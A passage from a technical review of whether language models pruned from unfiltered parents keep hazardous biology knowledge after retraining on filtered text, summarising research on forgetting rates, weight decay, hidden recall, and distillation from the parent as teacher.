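| SparseGPT, 2 of 4 | 60.9% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| SparseGPT, any weights | 65.4% | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

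Every pruned student scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher than the model trained from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens. With Minitron's width pruning, the difference was 6.4 points. It was larger on some of the harder tests, at 8.2 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and 10.2 on HellaSwag. With depth pruning, the difference was 4.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 6.1 on HellaSwag.

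The width-pruned student also shows that a test right after pruning can miss knowledge the weights still hold. Before retraining, it scored no better than guessing, and its perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from the parent's 15.8 to about 24,700. Xu, Lu and colleagues attribute this collapse to badly scaled signals between the layers. Yet after retraining, the student did much better than a model trained on the same text from random weights, so the weights it inherited from the parent must still have held something useful. A developer who tested such a student for hazardous knowledge before retraining it could easily conclude that pruning had removed everything.

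Sheared LLaMA's high score right after pruning isn't comparable with the other scores, because its method trains the weights while learning which parts of the model to remove.

### Why the shorter fresh start is the right comparison

Of the two models trained from random weights, the one trained on the 50 billion retraining tokens is the baseline for measuring what the pruned student inherited from its parent. This model and the student have the same shape and the same training text, so any difference between them, apart from chance variation between runs, must come from their starting weights. If a fact appeared in the parent's 200 billion tokens but not in the 50 billion, the baseline had no chance to learn it, and the student could know it only through the parent's weights.

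The model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens was trained on the fact directly. If it and the student that inherited the fact both know it, their equal scores don't measure how much knowledge survived pruning. A developer would make this comparison to decide whether training a large parent and pruning it is a better use of tokens than training the small model for longer. The answer depends on the method. The model trained from scratch for longer beat the depth-pruned Minitron student by 1.8 points and the width-pruned one by 1.2, but it scored slightly below FLAP, Sheared LLaMA and the sparse methods that could remove any weights. Most of these differences are small, and Xu, Lu and colleagues trained each model only once.

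The 250-billion result therefore doesn't show that pruned models inherit little. If the parent's data had included hazardous documents, the longer training run from scratch would have included them too.

### How much of the score is inherited

For comparison with width pruning's 6.4 points, the parent scored about 34 points above guessing. A model of the pruned student's size trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens of the retraining text reached about 75% of that margin, so the text alone could teach most of what the tests measured. The pruned student reached about 93%, so starting from the parent's weights added most of the rest.

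The experiment can't separate what the student inherited from what retraining taught it again, so it doesn't show that a student would keep only about a fifth of its parent's hazardous knowledge. The retraining text came from the same source as the parent's and covered the same subjects. The 6.4-point difference is too low because it leaves out anything the student inherited that the text also taught, since the model trained from scratch learned that too. But the retraining text may also have restored knowledge that pruning had weakened, which would make the difference too high. Filtered text would not restore hazardous knowledge in this way.

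In one variation that partly avoids the problem, Xu, Lu and colleagues pruned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on trillions of tokens from a different mixture, and retrained it on the same 50 billion tokens from DCLM. With width pruning, this student beat the model trained from scratch by 11.1 points. A parent that has learned more seems to pass on more, even when the retraining text comes from a different source. But the two sources surely overlap, since both draw heavily on the web.

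With a good filter, the effect of surviving hazardous knowledge would be easier to isolate than that of surviving general knowledge. A model trained from scratch on filtered text should score close to chance on questions that offer no shortcuts, as O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model did on the cloze questions. If a student pruned from an unfiltered parent and retrained on the same text without a teacher scored higher, most of the difference would come from its starting weights. However, the student might also be more capable in general, and better at working out answers from ordinary biology. To account for this, a researcher could train a second control on filtered text until it matches the student's general ability.

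These eight tests don't show how much hazardous knowledge survives. None of them covers virology or any other hazardous subject, and several, such as HellaSwag and Winogrande, mainly test common sense. The science tests come closest. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler school science questions, the width-pruned student scored 73.4% after retraining, compared with 75.1% for the parent and 65.1% for a model trained from scratch. With depth pruning, the student's lead over training from scratch on ARC-Easy was only 1.4 points.

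### Larger cuts and longer retraining

Some pruned models are far smaller than their parents, so it matters whether a student still inherits knowledge when pruning removes well over half of the parent. Xu, Lu and colleagues pruned their parent at four ratios, again retraining on 50 billion tokens. The table gives the student's average accuracy minus that of the model trained from scratch.

| Pruning ratio | Parameters left | Minitron depth | Minitron width |
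|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 billion | +3.7 points | +6.4 points |
| 62.5% | 2.8 to 3.1 billion | +1.2 points | +8.0 points |
| 75% | 1.9 to 2.0 billion | +0.7 points | +5.0 points |
| 81.3% | 1.5 billion | −0.2 points | +5.1 points |

According to the paper's abstract, the advantage nearly vanishes at the highest ratio, but this holds only for depth pruning. The width-pruned student kept a lead of 5.1 points at 81.3%. One volatile reading test, BoolQ, contributed a lot to that lead, but the lead still averages about 3.7 points across the other seven tests.

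The difference probably comes from how the remaining weights are spread across the parent's layers. At 81.3% pruning, the depth-pruned student keeps two of the parent's 32 layers whole and drops the rest. The width-pruned student keeps part of every layer, although its feed-forward matrices hold only about 12% of the parent's entries. That was still enough to give it a measurable head start, so a developer can't assume that a very small student has lost its parent's knowledge.

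The lead also shrinks with longer retraining. For width pruning at 50%, it was 16.5 points after 10 billion tokens, 6.4 after 50 billion, and about one point after both 250 and 500 billion. For depth pruning, it fell from 10.9 points to 0.8 over the same range. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA still led by 3.8 and 2.6 points after 500 billion tokens, and the width-pruned student of Meta's parent model led by 3.6.

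The lead shrank because the model trained from scratch caught up, not because the students got worse. The depth-pruned student's average rose from 64.4% after 50 billion tokens to 68.1% after 500 billion. The model trained from scratch could catch up because its training text covered the subjects on the tests. If a filter had removed a subject from that text, this model would stay near chance on it however long it trained, and the gap could close only if the student lost the knowledge it inherited from its parent.

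### Released students and the loss of reasoning

NVIDIA's released Minitron models, which are pruned from larger parents, can score close to the parent on tests of knowledge. According to von Rad and colleagues, the depth-pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.9% on MMLU and the width-pruned version 58.0%, compared with 61.4% for the parent. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the pruned models kept 99% and 91% of the parent's score. MMLU is closer to WMDP than common-sense tests are, since both ask factual questions with four options. But NVIDIA retrained the pruned models on general text, with the parent as their teacher. Without a comparison model trained the same way from random weights, it is impossible to tell how much of the 99% came from the inherited weights rather than the retraining.

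Reasoning recovered far less. Across three reasoning tests, the depth-pruned model kept an average of 47% of the parent's score, and the width-pruned model kept 61%. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school math problems, they scored 30.0% and 51.6%, compared with the parent's 76.8%.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) studied the depth-pruned model more closely in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. NVIDIA had released the model without the usual training to follow instructions, so the researchers first trained it on answers written by the unpruned model. It then solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, which was 49.2% of the parent's score, and kept 34.3% of the parent's score on a test of writing short programs. These shares aren't directly comparable with those in *UniComp*, because the two studies evidently used different baselines for the parent.

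The pruned model also did worse on a test that rambling or badly formatted answers could not affect. Shrestha and colleagues gave it sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only whether it ranked the correct digit first. The parent got 58% right. Pruning reduced that to 13%, and nearly 100 billion tokens of retraining plus the extra training did not restore it.

Shrestha and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments where they controlled the whole process. After removing a quarter of Llama's layers and retraining the model on the parent's answers, they recovered about 90% of the parent's accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required written solutions. Training directly on GSM8K's practice problems raised a pruned Llama's score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still short of the original model's 79.3%. They do not claim that recovery is impossible, and NVIDIA reported stronger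 results after several further stages of training, including some on mathematics and code.

A pruned student might answer WMDP questions almost as well as its parent but be much worse at planning an experiment or working out why one failed. Its score would then overstate how much it could help someone. But a developer who wants a useful model will try to repair its reasoning, and can do so by training it on mathematics and code that no biology filter would remove. A user could also get the facts from the student and the reasoning from a stronger model. Poor reasoning after pruning may therefore make inherited hazardous facts less dangerous for a while, but developers can't rely on it.

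## Whether retraining on filtered text erases inherited knowledge

A pruned model starts retraining with part of its parent's knowledge, and well-filtered text contains little that would reinforce the hazardous part. Language models forget material that no longer appears in their training data, so retraining might remove that knowledge on its own. Most of the evidence comes from unpruned models trained on invented facts or leaked test questions. It suggests that a typical retraining run would weaken inherited knowledge and might hide much of it, but probably wouldn't erase it all.

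### How quickly unrehearsed facts fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) added made-up facts to the training of OLMo, an open language model whose developers also published its training data and intermediate versions. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars, so OLMo could not have seen the facts before. The researchers resumed pretraining from several intermediate versions and inserted each passage once, or ten times at intervals of 100 steps. A step is one update of the weights, based here on about 4 million tokens. They then continued ordinary pretraining without the passages.

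Each time the model saw a passage, the probability it gave to the correct words rose, and then began to fall. The researchers measured how much of the gain remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(t) − ℓ_before] / [ℓ_peak − ℓ_before],

where ℓ is the log probability of the words that complete the fact. They found that R falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

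R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a · log(t₂ / t₁).

They call this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic. Forgetting therefore slows down, and a model loses as much between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the constant a was between 0.14 and 0.26. The researchers don't give the base of the logarithm. Part of the gain remained about 1,000 steps after the last insertion, which fits base 10 better than a natural logarithm. If the base is 10, each tenfold increase in steps removes 14 to 26% of the original gain.

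Small differences in this constant matter a great deal over a long retraining run. If the whole gain is present after one step, it would be gone after about 7,000 steps when a is 0.26, 100,000 when a is 0.20, and more than 10 million when a is 0.14. NVIDIA's 94-billion-token Minitron retraining would take about 23,000 steps of this size, so it could erase the whole gain for a fact with an a of 0.26 but leave nearly 40% of it for a fact with an a of 0.14. These figures are only a rough guide, because they extrapolate the formula far beyond the roughly 1,000 steps over which the researchers measured forgetting.

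Facts tended to fade more slowly when the model had seen them in different wordings than when it had seen the same passage repeatedly. A parent model probably learned hazardous biology from many papers that describe the same findings differently, so that knowledge may be relatively durable. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, also slowed forgetting. Using one-sixteenth as much text per step sped up forgetting and cut the estimated number of tokens needed to complete it by a factor of dozens.

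A parent trained on trillions of tokens might also have seen a common virology fact thousands of times, whereas the invented facts appeared at most ten times. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fact only if it sees it again before the previous gain has faded. If they are right, the hazardous facts a parent can recall are mostly those that appeared often enough for the gains to build up, and more would have to fade before the student forgot them. The experiment measured probabilities, not whether the model could state the facts, so it doesn't show when a student would stop being able to answer.

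### What weight decay does to inherited weights

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) measured how long a model kept its advantage on benchmark questions inserted into its training text. A model with 124 million parameters saw some of the questions 144 times. After training on 12.5 billion tokens of new text, it did no better on them than on questions it had never seen.

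When the researchers showed OLMo-7B each question four times, its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. After 25,000 more steps, or about 100 billion tokens, 87% of that gain had disappeared. NVIDIA's retraining was close to that length. Accuracy returned to normal on two of the four benchmarks but stayed about two points above normal on the others. OLMo-7B needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as OLMo-1B to forget the same amount, which matches the ratio of their sizes. By this rule, a student with half its parent's parameters would forget in half as many tokens.

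Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With weight decay, the weights after T steps are

θ_T = w_0 θ_0 − Σ_t w_t γ_t g_t, where w_t = (1 − γ_(t+1) λ)(1 − γ_(t+2) λ) … (1 − γ_T λ).

θ_0 denotes the starting weights, which in a pruned student come from the parent. γ_t is the learning rate at step t, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and g_t is the update from the text at step t. The factor w_0 is the fraction of each starting weight that remains in the sum.

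For example, suppose the weight decay is 0.1, the learning rate is a constant 0.0001, and retraining lasts 10,000 steps. Then

w_0 = (1 − 0.1 × 0.0001)^10,000 = 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.905.

About 90% of each inherited weight remains. Reducing this to 50% would take about 69,000 steps, and reducing it to 1% would take about 460,000, or about 1.8 trillion tokens at 4 million tokens per step. That is roughly 20 times as much text as NVIDIA used to retrain Minitron, but within the range Mistral used for its Ministral 3 models.

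Bordt and colleagues continued training the small model with four different weight-decay settings, and each time its advantage on the leaked questions shrank faster than w_0 would suggest. Stronger decay sped up forgetting, but the model also forgot without any decay. Weight decay shrinks the inherited pattern of weights almost uniformly, but updates from new text rearrange it. The 90% figure therefore doesn't mean that 90% of the inherited knowledge would survive.

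A value of w_0 near zero would not prove that the knowledge had gone. Each update depends on what the network already computes, so the inherited weights influence later updates even after their direct contribution has decayed. Training could in effect copy part of the inherited knowledge into the student's new weights.

Two other findings suggest that hazardous knowledge could last longer than a leaked question. The models remembered questions best when they saw them at fairly even intervals throughout training, better even than when they saw them mostly near the end. A parent trained on shuffled web text would see virology papers at similarly even intervals. Forgetting also depended on fresh text. When the researchers kept repeating the same 100 million tokens after the leak, the model always kept some of its advantage on the leaked questions. A developer with a small filtered dataset might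 therefore erase less of the knowledge by repeating that dataset many times than by training for the same number of steps on new text.

The experiment also tested memory of exact wording more than knowledge of a subject. A model that has forgotten a leaked question can still answer it as well as it answers similar questions it has never seen. Likewise, a student model could completely forget a particular virology paper and still know much of the virology in it.

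### Documents that the filter misses

Developers who train a model further on a narrow subject often mix in some of its original training text to stop it from forgetting everything else. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the original text is needed. They trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then on narrower collections such as company emails, mathematics problems or biomedical papers. The original web data made up between 0% and 5% of the later training text. They measured forgetting by how much worse the models became at predicting that web data. Mixing in 1% was enough to prevent forgetting, and it barely affected how well the models learned the new subject.

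They could predict the increase in loss on the original data from a formula:

increase = A · D^β / [(1 + Bp) N]^α + E,

where D is the amount of distinct new text, N is the number of parameters, p is the share of old text in the mix, and the other letters are constants fitted for each subject. In this formula, adding old text has the same effect as making the model 1 + Bp times larger. For biomedical papers, B is 474 and α is 0.69. Mixing in 1% of old text therefore works like making the model 5.7 times larger, and reduces the main term by 70%. Mixing in 0.1% reduces it by only 23%.

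Hazardous documents that a filter misses could be a serious problem for filtered retraining. The strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used missed about 2% of sensitive documents, so a student retrained on filtered data like the parent's would still see hazardous biology at about 2% of the original rate. When Bethune and colleagues mixed in 1% of the old data, their model saw each old subject at about 1% of its original rate, which was enough to prevent forgetting. A few missed documents might therefore preserve much of the hazardous knowledge a student had inherited. They would matter less to a model trained from scratch, which would have to learn the subject from them alone.

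This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it would fully hold. The researchers measured average loss across all the old data, so knowledge of a rare subject could have faded without changing the average much. The old text also covered many related subjects, which may have helped to preserve one another. The later training was also gentle, with at most 30 million tokens of distinct new text and a learning rate one-thirtieth of the pretraining peak, while a pruned student may retrain on tens of billions of new tokens.

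Even perfectly filtered text would partly protect inherited knowledge from erasure, because the ordinary biology in it reinforces much of the general knowledge that hazardous details depend on. A small model might lose the details but keep most of what it needs to relearn them.

### Recall that collapses and returns

A model can also stop recalling a fact that it still stores. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, which gave facts such as a person's hometown and employer. Group A's answers came from one half of the possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. The researchers then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from B's half.

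The model's recall of group A collapsed before it had learned much about the new people. As it learned the new facts, it began to recall group A again, even though those biographies never reappeared, and this recall then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without the collapse and return.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a much simpler model, in which the input for fact i is

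k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

The part μ is common to all facts, e_i is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the inputs have in common. Because the inputs overlap, training on new facts also changes how the network represents old ones. To a first approximation, the representation h of every old fact changes at the same rate,

dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. All the old representations therefore move in the same direction, towards the new answers. The model stops giving the old answers, but the differences between the old facts remain largely intact.

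The network also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. The shift helps at first because the model still has wrong answers for the new people. Once the model has learned the right answers, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it and the old facts become accessible again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss. When the researchers subtracted the shared change from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

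The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on real text, using facts it already knew. Training it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities caused the same collapse and partial return in recall of those facts. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers instead, recall of the old facts fell and never recovered. They attribute this difference to product names giving clues about the manufacturer, which keeps the shared shift useful, so training does not reverse it.

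However, most of those facts were still in the model. The researchers compared the weights before and after the new training and removed the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. The model could then recall most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Filtered retraining could hide hazardous knowledge in a similar way. The filtered text would rarely contain some of the technical terms that answer questions about hazardous biology, so training would make the student less likely to produce those terms, even if it still knew the answers. Real text is also full of useful clues, like the product names, so the knowledge might stay hidden for the whole run. But broad web text contains a huge range of answers, and in the small transformer, a wider range prevented the collapse and left only the slow decline, which does remove knowledge.

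It is unclear which effect would be stronger. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained language model and expect the recovery they describe to be weaker on real data. But their results are a good reason not to rely on a single low score during or after retraining. More training on harmless text might raise the score again, and even if it didn't, the model might still have the knowledge.

### A trace too small to affect behaviour

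*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how later training can make an example's influence invisible without removing it. The model has a single weight θ, which is also its output and starts at zero. It trains on one harmful example, whose label Y is +1 or −1, and on many safe examples labelled 0. Each step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current label.

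If the harmful example comes first, it sets θ to ηY. Each safe example then multiplies θ by 1 − η, so after n safe steps

θ = η (1 − η)^n Y.

With a rate of 0.01 and 500 safe steps, the size of θ is 0.01 × 0.99^500, or about 0.00007. The harmful answer is 1 or −1, so an ordinary test would not distinguish this output from zero. But the sign of θ still shows which label the model saw. If the harmful example had come last, θ would have been 0.01 or −0.01, about 150 times larger, but would have contained the same information. If a filter had removed the example before training, θ would be exactly zero and nobody could work out the label.

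In this model, filtering from the start removes the information, while training on safe data afterwards only shrinks its trace. Rosati and colleagues prove that reordering the examples can change how long the model takes to relearn the harmful one without changing the information in the weight.

The result is little guide to how useful such a trace would be. In this example, the remaining 0.00007 would save less than one-hundredth of a step if someone trained the model on the harmful example again at the same rate. In a real network, each weight combines the effects of a lot of text, so nobody could read a fact from its sign, and rounding the weights could destroy a trace this small. The safe examples also contradict the harmful one directly, because they can use the same input with a different label. Most filtered text would be unrelated to the hazardous fact, so it might shrink the trace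 much more slowly.

The researchers also trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a target task for a fixed number of steps at different points in a longer run on ordinary text. The tasks were sorting news articles by topic and generating short texts. When the target training came earlier, the model generally took longer to relearn the task. For news sorting, relearning became much faster only when the target training came near the end of the run. Later training on ordinary text can therefore remove much of a model's head start, even if it leaves some information behind. The experiment did not measure how much information remained, and the tasks were skills more than collections of facts.

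### When filtering starts

If filtering from the beginning works and later training only weakens what a model already knows, it matters how late a developer can start filtering. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question about behaviour in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety measures at the start, after 20%, or after 60% of training. The measures included rewriting harmful documents to explain the dangers, adding examples of refusals and, in some models, tagging harmful text. They also trained another model only on safe text throughout.

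The best time to introduce the safety measures depended on how the researchers generated text and whether they had trained the models further. With ordinary text generation, models that got the measures after 20% or 60% of training usually complied with the fewest harmful requests. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, introducing them at about 20% worked best. Introducing them at the beginning worked best when the researchers used a special tag to steer the model away from harmful text. Before any further training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary generation.

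These results don't show whether late filtering removes knowledge. The researchers measured whether models complied with harmful requests, not whether they had hazardous knowledge. A model can refuse a question it could answer well, or agree to help but give a wrong answer. The models also trained only on safe text before the safety measures began, so none of them switched from unfiltered to filtered text, as a student pruned from an unfiltered parent would.

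The Deep Ignorance models come closer to a direct test. However, none of the 18 models listed on the page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* was trained on unfiltered text in the first phase and filtered text in the second. The closest model used a weaker filter in the first phase and a stronger one in the second. It scored 31.0% on the average of the two corrected WMDP-Bio tests, compared with 30.5% for a model that used the weaker filter in both phases. Switching to the stronger filter made no clear difference, but the weaker filter had probably already kept out most of the knowledge that the second phase could have erased.

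A researcher could fill this gap with fairly little compute. EleutherAI has published the unfiltered model as it was after the first 500 billion tokens, when it already scored 36.1% on the cloze questions, almost the same as after the final phase. O'Brien and colleagues have also published the original text for the final phase and their filtering code. A researcher could apply the strong filter to that text and train the 500-billion-token model on it for 50 billion tokens, the same number as in the original final phase. This would take one-eleventh as much training as making a complete new model, or about 12,000 steps, which is close to the 10,000 in the weight-decay example.

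If the cloze score stayed near 36%, filtering the final phase would have left much of the knowledge intact. If it fell close to chance, a relearning test could help show whether the knowledge was gone or only hidden. EleutherAI has published 101 checkpoints from the first phase, so a researcher could start filtering at different points and measure how much starting later matters. Repeating the experiment after pruning the unfiltered model would show whether a smaller student forgets faster, as the measurements on OLMo suggest.

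## What the parent adds as teacher during retraining

Most evidence on forgetting comes from models trained to predict text, but developers usually retrain a pruned student to match its parent's outputs. If the parent is unfiltered, those outputs may add hazardous knowledge and slow the forgetting of whatever the student inherited through its weights.

### The distillation loss

A language model computes a score z_i for each possible next token i and turns the scores into probabilities:

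p(i) = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. The distillation loss averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_teacher log (p_teacher / p_student), over all positions in the text.

Sreenivas and colleagues retrained their pruned models with this loss alone, leaving out the usual loss on the actual next token. The pruned models did better than with ordinary training.

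With this loss, the text supplies only the context, and the teacher supplies the answer. Suppose a harmless document mentions that an institute keeps its samples in Leeds, while a document removed by the filter mentions others in York. After the words "The institute keeps its samples in", the two models might give these probabilities:

| Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.6 | 0.8 |
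| York | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, the loss is

0.6 log(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.1) = −0.173 + 0.330 + 0 = 0.157.

At a temperature of 1, distillation pushes each token's score in proportion to p_teacher − p_student. It therefore pushes Leeds down by 0.2 units and York up by 0.2, so the student learns about York even though York appears nowhere in its training text. Ordinary training on the same sentence would push Leeds up by 0.2 and York down by 0.1, because it treats the token in the text as the only right answer.

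The effect is much weaker when the teacher gives a token a low probability. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of pruned models, points out that the loss weights each token by the teacher's probability for it. If the teacher gave York a probability of 0.001 and the student gave it 0.0001, York would add only 0.0023 to the loss. The teacher probably gives hazardous answers very low probabilities in most sentences of filtered text, so each sentence would leak very little, although a retraining run contains billions of sentences.

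### Why harmless text may hold the student near its parent

If the student were an exact, unpruned copy of its parent, the distillation loss would be zero on every sentence. Apart from the effect of weight decay, training would change nothing, and the copy would keep all its hazardous knowledge however long the developer trained it on filtered text. Ordinary training would keep changing the copy, which would gradually lose that knowledge. Distillation does change a pruned student, but the changes pull its outputs back towards the parent's.

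A linear model illustrates how this could restore answers that the text never mentions. Let w* be the parent's weights and w_0 the student's weights after pruning. If the student trains to match the parent's outputs on harmless inputs, gradient descent from w_0 ends at

w = w_0 + P(w* − w_0),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that affects harmless inputs. On a hazardous input h, the remaining error is (w* − w_0) · (h − Ph). Training therefore repairs the hazardous answer as far as it depends on features that harmless text also uses, and leaves the rest as pruning left it. For example, suppose the parent's output on a hazardous question is 1.0, pruning lowers it to 0.4, and 80% of the loss involves features shared with ordinary biology. Retraining would bring the output back to 0.88. Real networks aren't linear, and a small student may be unable to match its parent everywhere,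 so the example is a guide to the direction of the effect and not its size.

Pruned students quickly return to their parent's outputs on general text. Muralidharan and colleagues cut their 15-billion-parameter model to about 8 billion and retrained it on 1.8 billion tokens. The distillation loss fell from 6.33 to 0.37 in the best width-pruned version and from 8.35 to 0.49 in the depth-pruned one. A randomly initialized model of similar size still had a loss of 2.34. For tokens drawn from the teacher's distribution, the width-pruned student typically assigned a probability about 1.4 times too low, compared with about 10 times for the randomly initialized model. The researchers didn't measure the match on hazardous text, where it could be much worse.

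Some methods use an earlier copy of a model as its teacher to prevent forgetting. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) trains a network on a series of tasks and uses an old copy to preserve earlier behaviour without the earlier data. When the network has to forget a class of examples, the method resets some weights and trains others against that class, and uses the teacher only to repair the remaining abilities. A developer who filters the retraining text but keeps the unfiltered parent as teacher may therefore be working against the filter. The forgetting rates that Chang, Bordt and their colleagues measured with ordinary training could overstate how quickly such a student forgets.

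### What passes when the text omits it

To isolate the teacher's contribution, researchers need students whose starting weights lack the knowledge. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, used such students in experiments with very small networks. They trained a one-layer transformer, the teacher, on 30% of all sums modulo 113 and stopped when it had memorized those sums but had not learned to add. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for some of the memorized sums.

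At a temperature of 10, the students also answered many of the withheld sums correctly, reaching 100% when they trained on a large enough share. They did poorly on sums the teacher had never seen, so they had learned what the teacher memorized rather than the rule. At a temperature of 0.1, which makes the probabilities nearly all-or-nothing, the choice of teacher made no difference. But the missing sums are much easier to reconstruct than a virology paper would be from ordinary web pages, because every sum has the same form.

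The effect was smaller in language models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and used it to teach a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary starting weights. The student matched the teacher's probabilities on general instructions unrelated to the test. On a 198-question subset of GPQA, it scored 29.8%, eight questions more than the 25.8% scored by a student whose teacher had no GPQA training. Guessing would score 25%. On ARC-Challenge the difference was 7.7 points, but two Gemma students gained nothing on that test from a teacher trained for it.

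*Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* found even less across eight classification tests. Students of a teacher trained on the test data improved less, if at all, than models trained on that data directly, and their improvement was statistically significant in only two cases. The teacher's outputs can evidently carry knowledge that the text lacks, but the amount seems small for a student without that knowledge in its weights.

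### Memorized passages

Distillation also tends to make a model memorize less text word for word than ordinary training does. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same passages, one by ordinary training and one by matching the larger model's probabilities. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given the first 50 tokens, could produce exactly the next 50.

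The teacher memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinarily trained model 0.17%, and the distilled student 0.07%. Nearly all the passages the student memorized (676 of 706) were easy to memorize, and both other models had memorized them. The student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher memorized and the ordinarily trained model did not. In other model families, passages memorized only by the teacher and student made up a larger share of the student's total, reaching 27% with Qwen3. The student still memorized less than the ordinarily trained model in those families.

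The researchers' explanation is that ordinary training forces a small model to give high probability to the exact next token, even in passages too complex for it to predict well, while a distilled student can remain uncertain. The distilled student could therefore learn fewer rare laboratory details from its retraining text.

In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages from the student's training text but kept the teacher that had trained on them. The new student memorized four passages, none of them among the 706. Filtering the student's text therefore prevented almost all verbatim copying, even with an unfiltered teacher.

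That is encouraging, but a pruned student's starting weights may already contain the passage, and matching the parent could preserve it. Hazardous knowledge also doesn't depend on exact wording. The distilled students memorized less than the ordinarily trained ones but predicted new text better, so they learned more of the teacher's general knowledge. A virology finding that appears in many papers may transfer more like general knowledge than like a memorized passage.

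### The untested combination

The table combines the student's starting weights with the teacher's training. In the unfiltered-teacher column, the student's retraining text omits the material in question.

| Student's start | Filtered teacher | Unfiltered teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh start, or weights without the knowledge | Lee and colleagues: student relearns Korean slowly | Behrens and Zdeborová, Mansurov and colleagues, Borkar and colleagues: some knowledge can pass, usually little in language models |
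| Warm start from weights with the knowledge | Lee and colleagues: student relearns Korean quickly | No published measurement of hazardous knowledge found |

The combination closest to common practice is to prune an unfiltered parent, then retrain the pruned model on filtered text with the parent as teacher. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much hazardous knowledge the pruned model retains after this retraining.

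The two sources of knowledge could reinforce each other, so adding up the other results wouldn't show their combined effect. Small probabilities in a teacher's outputs might be too weak a signal to teach a new student anything about virology, yet strong enough to keep a student from forgetting what it already knows. Bethune and colleagues found that, with text, mixing in 1% of the old data was enough to prevent forgetting. It is unknown whether small probabilities in a teacher's outputs can have the same effect.

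A researcher could test the parent's contribution as teacher directly with the Deep Ignorance models, because the unfiltered and strongly filtered versions have the same size and similar training. The researcher would prune the unfiltered model and retrain three copies of the pruned model on the same filtered text, one with the unfiltered parent as teacher, one with the filtered model as teacher, and one with no teacher. Differences between the copies' scores on the cloze questions would show what the unfiltered parent's outputs contributed.

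### Whether a pruned student shares its parent's initialization

Models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained teachers to favour an animal, had them write sequences of numbers, and trained students on the numbers. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Among Pythia students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 points when the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model. It was 6.0 points when they started from the same random weights but saw the pretraining data in a different order, and 0.8 points when both the starting weights and the data order differed.

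A pruned student starts with many of its parent's trained weights, so the two share more than a random initialization. This could make traits pass more easily from the parent than from an unrelated teacher. But when students in Tang and colleagues' experiments matched the teacher's probabilities, coming from the same model as the teacher gave no consistent advantage. Matching probabilities is closer to how developers retrain pruned models, although these students trained on text they generated themselves and used the divergence in the reverse direction.

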